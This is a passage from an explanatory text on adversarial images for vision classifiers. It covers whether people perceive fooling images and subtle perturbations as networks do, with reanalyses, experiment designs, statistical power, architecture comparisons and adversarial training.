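In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues published pictures that looked like abstract patterns or television static, but networks confidently labelled them as familiar objects. Most of these fooling images don't start from a photograph, so they aren't adversarial perturbations in the sense used so far. Nguyen and colleagues described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but hadn't tested this on people.

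In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each picture. They ran eight experiments online, with 200 people in most of them and 400 in the last.

The first experiment used 48 patterns that AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People saw each pattern above two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and for 45 of the 48 patterns they chose it more often than not.

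Zhou and Firestone recognized that a person could prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are orange-yellow. They repeated the experiment using the machine's first and second choices as the two labels, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". Most people still picked the machine's first choice more often than its second, though agreement was lower than before.

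In two further experiments, people chose from all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer and the other answered the question "What is this?", and the results were almost identical. In the first group, the machine's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

The remaining experiments covered other kinds of attack:

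- **Static.** People saw eight static-like images together and picked the one that best matched a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins for reference.
- **Digits.** People saw handwritten digits with enough altered pixels to change a network's answer, and guessed which wrong digit the network had reported.
- **Patches.** People saw photographs with a small, conspicuous disturbance in one corner, which made a network call a daisy a jaguar, for instance.
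- **3D objects.** People saw three views of a computer-rendered object, such as an orange with a texture that made a network call it a power drill.

Agreement was above chance in every case. Zhou and Firestone inferred "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the image features that people and machines use, or can use, to label an image. They did not expect this to extend to small changes to every pixel. In the best-known example, a faint perturbation changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", and they doubted that people would see the gibbon even in a forced choice. The later experiments used subtler perturbations, much closer to that example.

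### What counts as agreement

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. A reader could easily mistake these figures for the average rate of agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the public data to calculate that average in all eight experiments.

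| Images | Options | People above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
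| Static | 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Patches | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The difference is greatest with 48 labels. A person who guesses at random among 48 labels on each of 48 trials should match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that this rule would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing. By luck, 26% would get two or more matches, and half of the 37% with one match would add 19%. None of the 335 people in the two experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the trials.

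Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, which published the signed review along with the replies of Dujmović and colleagues. The review compares the two measures to two ways of judging a diet, by how many people lost weight or by how much they lost on average. If 95% of dieters lose something, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if the average loss is small. The count is therefore a fair answer to Nguyen and colleagues, who had said the images were totally unrecognizable. But the average is the better measure of how closely a network matches people, because that depends on how much they agree.

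Another reanalysis of the same data, a blog post called *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, counts people as agreeing with the machine only if their individual scores were significantly above chance. By this standard, 81.2% of people agreed in the first experiment, but only 31.3% did when choosing between the machine's first and second choices, and 8.4% did with the static images. The last figure is weaker evidence against agreement than it looks, because each person had only eight trials with the static images and the post's strict test, based on 99% confidence intervals, required at least five matches. Random guessing would produce that many only about 0.12% of the time.

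The post also points out that all eight static images stayed on the screen, so people could rule out those they had already used. This can't explain the result by itself, because someone who matches eight labels to eight images at random, using each image once, still gets one in eight right on average. Ruling images out would help only people who already had some information about the correct matches, though it could make them seem to know more than they did.

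The post's more serious observation is that people shown the digits answered "8" very often, whatever the machine's answer had been. This may be because stray marks make many digits look a little like an 8. Average agreement was also only about five points above chance, so I wouldn't put much weight on that experiment.

### Changing the labels and the images

Dujmović and colleagues also looked at the 48 patterns one by one. When people could choose from all 48 labels, their agreement with the machine was at or below chance for 21 of the patterns. For at least three-quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often was not the machine's. A few patterns accounted for a large share of the agreement, and one of these, labelled "chainlink fence", looked like a chain-link fence.

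They then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. In the first, two groups saw the same ten patterns but were offered different wrong labels. One group chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. For the other group, the experimenters picked wrong labels that shared some obvious feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve that the network had labeled a volcano. This group agreed with the machine only 28.5% of the time. The network had chosen its label from all thousand ImageNet labels, including these alternatives, with more than 99% confidence.

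The second experiment changed the patterns instead. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm had produced five patterns for each category, and a separate group of 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the category. For the patterns picked as most similar, agreement with the network was well above 25%. For those picked as least similar, it was significantly below 25%, although the network was equally confident about both sets. The "penguin" images, for example, therefore can't all appeal to a concept of "penguin" that people and the network share.

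Next, they compared patterns made to fool a network trained on ImageNet photographs with patterns made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits. People chose from ten labels, so they would agree with the network 10% of the time by chance. Agreement reached 26% for the photograph network but was close to chance for the digit network. Static-like images made to fool the digit network produced no detectable agreement.

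The fourth experiment produced the clearest failure. Dujmović and colleagues started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient, much as in the iterated attack described earlier, until AlexNet or another network, ResNet-18, classified it as a particular object with more than 99% confidence. People then had to say which of three such images contained that object. They did no better than chance overall, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any single image.

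This null result is weaker evidence about human vision than it seems. Each image was made using a single network, and Liu and colleagues had found that targeted attacks on a single network seldom produce the chosen label even in other networks. The reviewers raised this problem, asking whether a second copy of AlexNet would recognise images made for the first. If it wouldn't, there would be little reason to expect people to recognise them.

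Dujmović and colleagues responded by adding a fifth experiment, with 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the wrong labels were random, but less often than chance when the wrong labels were chosen to compete with the networks' label. This is good evidence that images that fool many networks don't necessarily fool people. But the patterns came from Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, not the gradient method used in the fourth experiment, so it remains unclear whether that experiment's images would have fooled a second network.

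### The case for educated guesses

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people mostly make educated guesses. They notice something superficial, such as a colour or a curve, rule out the labels that don't fit, and pick from the rest. A simple model shows how much of the data this could explain. Suppose a person sees n labels, one of which is the machine's, and that each wrong label has a probability q of also fitting the obvious features of the image. If the person discards every label that doesn't fit and guesses among the others, the expected agreement is

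$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{nq}$$

If half of all random labels fit, q is 0.5, and the formula predicts 75% agreement when there are two labels to choose from and 47% when there are four. The experiments found 74.2% and 49.8%. If the experimenters choose wrong labels that always fit, q is 1, and agreement with four labels should fall to 25%, compared with the 28.5% they found.

With 48 labels the model predicts only 4%, but people scored 10%, so they must have had more clues for at least some patterns. If they recognised just three of the 48 outright, like the chain-link fence, and guessed as the model assumes on the rest, the average would be 10%.

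The averages can therefore be explained without supposing that people and networks share any detailed representation of bagels or volcanoes, though this doesn't prove that people were guessing. On this model, people can use a typical pattern to rule out about half of the alternatives. They would have to halve the list about ten times to get from a thousand labels to one.

The experiment with the machine's first and second choices was meant to rule out this kind of explanation. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network put more than 99% of its confidence in its first choice, so there is no reason to think that its distant second choice would be the hardest alternative for a person. A pretzel might happen to be a good competitor for a bagel, but finding the strongest competitor in general requires knowing what the image looks like to people.

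### Performance and competence

The best reply on behalf of Zhou and Firestone is to start by accepting much of this. Firestone writes in a review that both sides think people were making educated guesses, and that the network may be doing something similar. AlexNet can't output "grey bars on a swirling background". It has to pick the best of a thousand labels, and "crossword puzzle" may be the best available. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but a classifier has no way to express the difference between looking like something and looking to be that thing.

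Firestone develops the point in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under particular conditions. Babies may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Similarly, a person and a network could see an image in much the same way but describe it differently because the network is limited to a fixed list of labels. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter gives the person a list too.

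Some differences between people and machines remain after such adjustments. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks tested in earlier work performed at or near chance. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the limits of human eyesight couldn't explain the result, because people did well.

I think the distinction is right, but limits on performance can produce matching answers without a shared ability as well as hide an ability that is shared. Giving people a short list of labels produces such matches whenever only one label is plausible. It also doesn't put people in quite the same position as the network, which chose from a thousand labels while people chose from between two and 48. The network would give the same answer from a shorter list, because removing other labels doesn't change which one it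 ranks highest. People's answers changed a great deal with the list, even though the image and the machine's label stayed the same. That difference is hard to dismiss as a superficial effect of the list.

The objection to Dujmović and colleagues' wrong labels is stronger. The experimenters used their own judgment to pick labels that seemed to fit the images well, and other people then favored those labels too. Firestone calls this almost a form of double-dipping. The objection applies even more to the fifth experiment, added after the review, in which 20 people first suggested names for each pattern and the experimenters used these to choose the competing labels. Agreement below chance is therefore not very surprising. The experiments refute the claim that people would find the machine's label the most fitting out of a thousand, but Zhou and Firestone never made that claim. They needed only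 the weaker claim that the label fits better than a random one, and the averages in the table support it in all eight experiments. Firestone reports that Nguyen, too, came to think "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

But as Dujmović and colleagues point out in their reply, Zhou and Firestone had also written that human and machine classification were "robustly related" and that agreement was surprisingly universal. The new experiments are fair evidence against those stronger statements, because a robust relation shouldn't depend so heavily on which wrong labels are on the screen.

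People may miss some of these patterns because of their eyes, not because of how they recognise objects. Firestone offers this as a reply to the fourth experiment, where the images were fine-grained static, and cites the 2018 Google experiment, in which the attack had to work through a simulated retina and then affected people. Dujmović and colleagues answer that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail on changes that everyone can see, such as altered colours or an unusual pose.

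Given later findings, the 2018 result is not good evidence that the simulated retina made the difference. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the blurring layer in 2023 but could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from it. This doesn't rule out eyesight as a factor, because they also rescaled and rotated the images at random during the attack, which could have removed much of the same fine detail.

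### What a score would depend on

The problems with these experiments also affect any attempt to grade a network by people's responses. Agreement on the same ten patterns was 49.8% or 28.5%, depending on which wrong labels people were offered. If one laboratory tested a network with random alternatives and another tested a second network with competing ones, the first network could look far more human-like even if the two were identical. The wording of a label can matter too. One of the patterns in the dispute was labelled "lesser panda", and Firestone suspects that more people would have chosen the label if it had used the animal's familiar name, red panda.

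The choice of images is harder to standardise. According to the blog post, an image that really looks like its label isn't adversarial, so agreement about it is unremarkable. Dujmović and colleagues followed the same reasoning in their fifth experiment and removed patterns that were simply good pictures of the category. But if experimenters remove every image that people and the network label the same way, they will find no agreement and learn nothing about the network. If they keep such images, a few of them, such as chain-link fences, can account for much of the average agreement. To compare two networks fairly, experimenters would have to choose images by a rule fixed before anyone looks at them, and report how agreement varies from image to image.

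Accidental clues can also affect the results. Elsayed and colleagues removed photographs with large green lawns from their set of cat and dog images because almost all of them showed dogs, so people could have answered from the colour alone. In later experiments with subtler perturbations, people choose between two versions of one photograph rather than between competing labels. The experimenter still chooses the photograph, the target and the comparison image, and each choice can change how often people's answers match the network's.

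## Subtle perturbations with unlimited viewing time, and a comparison of two architectures

The 2018 experiment didn't show whether its perturbations made people see something dog-like or merely hid the cat. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem in Experiments 2 to 4 of their 2023 study by asking people to compare two altered copies of one photograph, as in the vase example, instead of saying what a picture showed. Recognising the object didn't help people choose between the copies.

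Each pair stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key. The experiments ran online. Each participant made 96 choices, plus eight easy ones to check attention, such as picking the more cat-like of a cat and a dog. Participants knew their answers would be compared with a machine's, but were instructed to use their own perceptual judgment. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, so even the largest was half the 2018 budget.

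The perturbations raised or lowered the ensemble's score for a broad category c, such as "dog":

$$S_c = \log\sum_{i\in c} e^{S_i} \;-\; \log\sum_{j\notin c} e^{S_j}$$

Here Sᵢ is the raw score for ImageNet class i, and the result is the log odds that the picture shows any kind of dog. ImageNet has 7 bottle classes, far fewer than it has for dogs. When an experiment compared one target with another, the researchers drew the same number of classes from each so that the dog perturbations had no built-in advantage.

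### What each pair of images rules out

Experiment 2 used photographs that actually showed the target. One copy of a cat picture was perturbed to raise the cat score, and the other to lower it. The main advantage of this design is that anyone can understand the question of which copy looks more cat-like. But the perturbations might sharpen one copy and blur the other, and a sharper picture of a cat may look more cat-like for reasons unrelated to networks.

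Experiment 3 used two copies of a photograph of something other than a cat. One copy had a perturbation aimed at "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This is a stricter control than the upside-down perturbation used in 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph often resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. However, the same pattern can be easier to see in one place than in another, so people might pick the copy that looks more damaged. A control experiment found that the unflipped copies did look more distorted, but that this didn't explain people's choices.

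Experiment 4 used pairs like the "cat" and "truck" copies of the vase, and controlled for such preferences by asking which copy in each pair was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others. Suppose the cat copy looks more distorted, and people pick it 70% of the time whatever the question. They will agree with the network on 70% of the cat trials and 30% of the truck trials, which averages 50%. Any preference that ignores the question cancels out in the same way. The drawback is that people may interpret the question differently when they have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette is more cat-like.

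In all three designs, people favoured the copy that the networks favoured, and the designs are much more convincing together than separately. A general preference for sharper pictures could explain the result of Experiment 2, but it would cancel out in Experiment 4. Confusion over a strange question might affect the result of Experiment 4, but Experiment 2 asked an ordinary question.

| Experiment | The two copies | Participants | How often people chose the predicted copy, averaged over budgets (95% interval) | Correlation with an unattacked network, by image |
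|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53% to 55% | 0.13 |
| 3 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same perturbation flipped | 396 | 55% to 57% | 0.29 |
| 4 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% | 0.18 |

Experiments 2 and 3 used cats, dogs, birds and bottles as targets. Each pair of targets in Experiment 4 combined an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). Someone who noticed a hint of fur in one copy and a hint of straight edges in the other could do better than chance without picking up anything specific to cats or trucks. Experiment 3 can't exclude this either, because its flipped perturbation wasn't aimed at a rival animal. Repeating Experiment 4 with cat and dog as the targets would test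 this. The 2018 experiment found a bias between those two, but with much larger perturbations.

Veerabadran and colleagues also checked simpler explanations. People made few mistakes when they classified single altered images, even at 16 levels, so the perturbations hadn't made the images look clearly like cats. Conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture across a plain sky, did not seem to sway people more than inconspicuous ones. Shuffling the data removed the effects.

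To check whether a few unusual images produced the whole result in Experiment 4, the researchers tested whether the choice rates for individual images followed a bell curve. In almost all conditions, they found no evidence of a departure from one. This is fairly weak reassurance, because each image received only about 24 choices (about 37,000 choices across 1,536 images). Chance alone would then give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which could easily hide a minority of images with true rates of 60% or 65%.

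### How large the bias is

The bias grew with the budget in all three experiments and was already reliable at a budget of 2 levels. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials at that budget. If the four budgets count equally, the other three must average roughly 56% to 59% to produce the reported average of 55% to 57%.

These figures roughly fit the linear toy model, in which a person's response grows in proportion to the perturbation. If the rate is 52% at 2 levels, proportional growth would give about 54%, 58% and 66% at the larger budgets, and an average of 57.5% across all four. That is slightly above the reported interval, but rounding in the 52% could explain the difference.

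At 2 levels, people's 52% and the unattacked network's 85.3% measure different things, so the large gap between them can mislead. A network normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same pair, so its 85.3% is a share of pairs. The human figure is a share of single choices pooled from many people, and each choice is partly random.

Suppose that every pair has a true human choice rate of 52%, and that n people vote on each one. The majority picks the predicted copy with a probability of about

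$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(0.52-0.50)\sqrt{n}}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(0.04\sqrt{n})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 25 people this is 58%, and with 700 it is about 85%, the same as the network. So a population could carry nearly as much information about the target as the network does, even though each person's choice is close to a coin flip. Voting would help much less if a small share of the pairs produced most of the bias.

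Inattention explains little of the gap. If people had the network's preferences but sometimes guessed, they would have to guess on 94% of trials for the figure to fall from 85.3% to 52%. Someone who guessed on every trial would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight attention checks. In Experiment 4, which allowed one mistake, the chance would be 9 in 256.

Veerabadran and colleagues also regard inattention as a minor factor. They put more weight on four differences between people and the networks they attacked. The networks learn from poorer data, they learn only to classify, they do not explicitly represent three-dimensional structure or separate objects, and most of them lack the feedback connections found throughout the visual cortex. They cite studies in which reducing one of these differences made networks more robust. That evidence makes the list plausible, but the studies did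 not test human susceptibility.

The correlations in the table are in some ways a better test of alignment than the average bias, because they measure whether a network can predict which images will sway people. They are all positive and statistically significant, but small. The noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given how much people disagree, would also be low with only 24 choices per image. If the true rates varied between images with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.44.

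However, the correlations pool all four budgets. Larger perturbations sway people more and probably sway the network more too, which would produce a positive correlation even if the network's responses didn't predict which images were effective at a given budget. Correlations within each budget would avoid this problem.

### Two architectures scored separately

The researchers then compared two kinds of network, which is close to what their proposal calls for. A convolutional network applies small filters at every position in an image and then applies more filters to the results, so it combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. Its design borrows from the visual cortex. A self-attention network, or vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A single layer can combine information from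 all the patches. This design came from language processing and wasn't modelled on the visual system.

One ensemble combined two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ResNet-200, and the other combined two vision transformers, ViT-L16 and ViT-B32. All four networks were trained on the same in-house Google image collection and then on ImageNet. The ensembles' ImageNet accuracy was almost equal, at 86.3% for the convolutional networks and 86.6% for the transformers. Differences in training data or accuracy are therefore unlikely to explain any difference in how the ensembles' adversarial images affect people, though two networks of each kind are a small sample.

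In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted image 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from the convolutional ensemble and 52.5% of the time when they came from the self-attention ensemble. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

### How many trials a comparison needs

A difference of one percentage point is very hard to measure with yes-or-no choices. The usual formula for the number of trials needed to distinguish a choice rate p from 50% is roughly

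$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice when both answers are about equally likely. For a rate of 52%, the formula gives about 4,900 trials, or 51 people making 96 choices each.

Telling 51.5% from 52.5% takes about 39,200 trials for each model, or about 408 people making 96 choices each. Halving the difference quadruples the number of trials, and having two uncertain rates instead of one doubles it again.

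The published comparison was smaller than this. Its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for each rate, as roughly 14,000 to 17,000 independent trials would give. An experiment with that precision would find a true one-point difference statistically significant a little less than half the time, so the result can't show that the two architectures sway people equally. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 2 points, and its upper end is larger than the convolutional networks' whole effect of 1.5 points.

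These numbers hold only if trials are independent and people pay as much attention as these participants did. If a new group guessed on an extra 20% of trials, every effect would shrink to 80% of its size, and the required number of trials would rise by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56. The 4,900 would become about 7,700, and the 39,200 would become about 61,000. Attention checks remove only some of these people, because someone who guesses on a fifth of trials gets a tenth of the easy questions wrong and has a 43% chance of passing all eight.

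Choices by the same person also tend to resemble one another, so 96 choices by one person usually carry less information than single choices by 96 people. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If people's true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ρ is about 0.01. With 96 choices per person, the factor is 1.95, which raises the sample size from 39,200 to about 76,000.

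That correction applies if each person judges images from only one of the two networks. *Design effect in multicenter studies* derives a more general version, 1 + (S − 1)ρ, for medical trials that recruit patients at several hospitals. S measures how unevenly the treatments are spread among the hospitals. If every hospital has the same mix of treatments, S falls below 1 and clustering makes the comparison more precise. Here, participants correspond to hospitals and networks to treatments, so each participant should judge equal numbers of images from both networks. A tendency such as unusually sharp eyesight then affects both scores.

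Variation between images is harder to deal with because recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. Suppose each network's effect varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other network's. Detecting a one-point difference between the networks would then take about 390 photographs, even with unlimited participants. Fewer would be enough if the same photographs tend to work well for both networks.

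Psychologists often overlook this problem. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most power formulas don't cover experiments in which a sample of people judges a sample of stimuli. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments; this comparison needs about 25 times as many. In their main tests, Veerabadran and colleagues treat each person as the unit of analysis, which accounts for clustering by person but doesn't show how much the results would change with a new set of photographs.

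### The same architectures side by side

Experiment 5 compared the two ensembles directly. Its 396 participants saw two copies of a photograph, one perturbed using the convolutional ensemble and the other using the self-attention ensemble. Both perturbations had a budget of 16 levels and aimed at the same target, such as "cat". Participants chose the copy that looked more like the target, and this time they clearly preferred the self-attention images. The reported 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 13 percentage points. If that is the distance from 50%, people chose those images on about 61% or 62% of trials.

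Greater statistical precision can't account for the change, because it narrows the interval around a preference without making the preference stronger. In the toy model, rates of 51.5% and 52.5% correspond to shifts of 0.038 and 0.063 standard deviations of a person's trial-to-trial fluctuation. If only those shifts mattered, people comparing the two images directly should choose the self-attention one about 51% of the time.

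Some of the discrepancy could arise because Experiment 5 used the largest perturbation budget. If the separate scores came from perturbations of 2 levels, and the effect grew in proportion to the budget, the prediction would rise to about 58%, which is much closer to the observed preference but still below it.

There is also an important difference in design. Suppose a perturbation from a given network makes an image more attractive to choose by an amount b whatever its target, perhaps because it adds visible structure. Suppose it adds a further amount s if its target matches the question. The two methods then measure

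$$\text{scored separately: } (b+s)-b = s$$

$$\text{side by side: } (b_{\text{att}}+s_{\text{att}})-(b_{\text{conv}}+s_{\text{conv}})$$

The term b cancels out only when both images come from the same network. Experiment 5 compared images from different networks, so it lacked the main advantage of Experiment 4. People might have chosen the self-attention images because they looked more cat-like, or because something else about them attracted attention in a forced choice.

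To separate these possibilities, the experimenters could aim both perturbations at "truck" and still ask which copy is more cat-like. If people preferred the self-attention images just as strongly, the preference would have little to do with cats. In Experiment 5, the experimenters asked only about the target category of both perturbations.

### Shape, edges and visibility

Veerabadran and colleagues favour the interpretation that self-attention networks rely more on shape and therefore represent images more as people do. They found that the self-attention perturbations tended to follow edges in the original photograph. To measure this, they smoothed each perturbation with a filter that preserves strong edges, ran an edge detector over the result, and counted the pieces of edge it found. The self-attention perturbations contained significantly more pieces than the convolutional ones.

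People's preferences also correlated with the difference in edge counts, but only at 0.16 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25), which accounts for about 3% of the variation in rank between image pairs. Each pair received roughly 90 judgments, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason the correlation is so low. The edge count may be too crude to capture what people notice. The result gives equally weak support to the explanation based on shape and to the idea that people simply chose the image with more visible edges. Clearer edges along an omelette's own outline also don't obviously make it look more like a cat.

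The other evidence is shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. Researchers test networks on pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The self-attention ensemble scored 46.9% and the convolutional ensemble 41.7%. Both classified by texture more often than by shape, while people rely mainly on shape.

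A gap of five points is hard to interpret because the score is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures correctly gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. Suppose the convolutional networks named 35 shapes and 49 textures correctly per hundred pictures. Self-attention networks that also named 35 shapes but only 40 textures would score about 46.7%, almost exactly the reported figure, without being any better at recognising shape.

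The test pictures have problems too. In Kim and colleagues' study, people's agreement scores were 0.73 for the shapes in them but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks when the researchers removed the background texture and kept only the texture inside the object. Some apparent insensitivity to shape may therefore be a response to the background.

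Another possible explanation is visibility, because people generally see very fine patterns less well than coarser ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered the fine detail out of perturbed images and then gradually restored it. The perturbations began to harm vision transformers when the images still contained only coarse and medium patterns, but harmed convolutional networks mainly through medium and fine patterns. If the same were true in Experiment 5, people might have preferred the self-attention images because those perturbations were easier to see.

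But *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) suggests the opposite. It examined networks from the same two families as Experiment 5 and found that the vision transformer's perturbations spread across nearly the whole range from coarse to fine, while the convolutional networks' perturbations were mostly coarse. The studies used different attacks, and Chen and colleagues worked with much smaller images, so either pattern could hold for the images that people saw. Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that the two sets differed in brightness or contrast, but those don't measure how visible a pattern is.

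Other comparisons of the architectures don't clearly support the ranking in Experiment 5. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured whether perturbations fall on the parts of a photograph that people use to recognise the object, such as an animal's face. On average, the perturbations of 127 convolutional networks matched those parts better than the perturbations of 123 vision transformers did. This is the reverse of people's preference in Experiment 5, but the results don't directly contradict each other, because the study used untargeted perturbations, which need only disrupt recognition of the original object. A targeted perturbation that makes a vase look slightly more like a cat could do so far from the parts that identify the vase.

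Reznik and colleagues also found a slight advantage for convolutional networks, in their case among adversarially trained networks. On images built to make other networks disagree, a ResNet-101 matched people's choices more often than either of two transformers did. They did not attribute the advantage to architecture, because the networks' training differed and they had only one trained copy of each. Experiment 5 controlled the training data much better, but it tested only four networks, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from the peculiarities of those networks either.

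### Shared sensitivity to image statistics

Both ensembles swayed people in the predicted direction. The self-attention networks did at least as well as the other ensemble, even though their structure doesn't resemble the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore conclude that the overlap between people and networks can't come mainly from a cortex-like structure, and they credit a shared sensitivity to higher-order statistics of natural images.

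The spread of brightness values in an image is a first-order statistic. Correlations between pairs of pixels are second-order, and determine how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains in each direction. Higher-order statistics, such as the way short edges line up to form the outline of an ear, involve three or more pixels. Neurons, convolutions and self-attention could all come to use such regularities.

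The idea is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate higher-order statistics. Flipping a perturbation in Experiment 3 preserved its first-order statistics and, apart from swapping left and right, its second-order ones too. People, however, see the perturbation added to a photograph. The variance of the combined image is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(\delta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,\delta)$$

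and flipping δ changes the last term. A perturbation that follows the light and dark areas of the photograph, for instance, increases its contrast, while the flipped version may not. The two copies could therefore differ in quite simple statistics.

Experiment 4 is harder to explain in this way because people's choices depended on the question. But its targets always paired an animal with a manufactured object, and photographs of manufactured objects tend to contain more horizontal and vertical structure, which is a second-order difference. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by scrambling the cat and truck perturbations so that each kept its second-order statistics but lost its aligned edges. If people asked about cats still chose the image with the scrambled cat perturbation, second-order statistics would be enough to explain at least part of the bias.

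If the researchers' explanation is right, networks trained on the same photographs may learn much the same statistics whatever their architecture, and their perturbations would then sway people to a similar degree. Measuring human susceptibility might therefore work better for telling apart networks trained on different images than networks with different architectures. The nearly equal results for the two ensembles fit this, though the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

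No independent replication of Experiments 2 to 5 appears to have been published by December 2026. In the original work, the bias in Experiments 2 to 4 appeared in all twelve conditions, with about 100 people in each. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed only image credits and references. The participants' responses are public, so other researchers could reanalyse them, allowing for variation between photographs as well as between people.

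## Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

When Veerabadran and colleagues scored convolutional networks and vision transformers separately, architecture changed people's choices by only about one percentage point. Training method matters far more. Adversarially trained networks are trained on perturbed images so that small perturbations no longer change their answers, and perturbations computed on such a network can make most people name a different animal.

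### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss small on the training images. The loss is a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this procedure:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

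Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and 𝔼 for the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep this increased loss small. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of photographs, the computer runs a few steps of the iterated attack on each photograph, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed photographs correctly.

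The attack isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached were all similarly high. It is therefore reasonable to train against whichever peak the attack finds.

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on normal photographs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why with a simple model. In the model, one feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but has the wrong sign in 5% of images. Another 10,000 features average only +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average identifies about 99.9% of images correctly, so ordinary training relies on them. An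 attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can make a cat's weak features look like a dog's, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and is right 95% of the time.

Both the model and Ilyas and colleagues' two-pixel example suggest that perturbations from an adversarially trained network should look more meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues argue that because people ignore most tiny changes to an image, a network trained to ignore them too should be closer to human vision. The gradients of their adversarially trained networks followed visible features of the image much more closely than those of standard networks.

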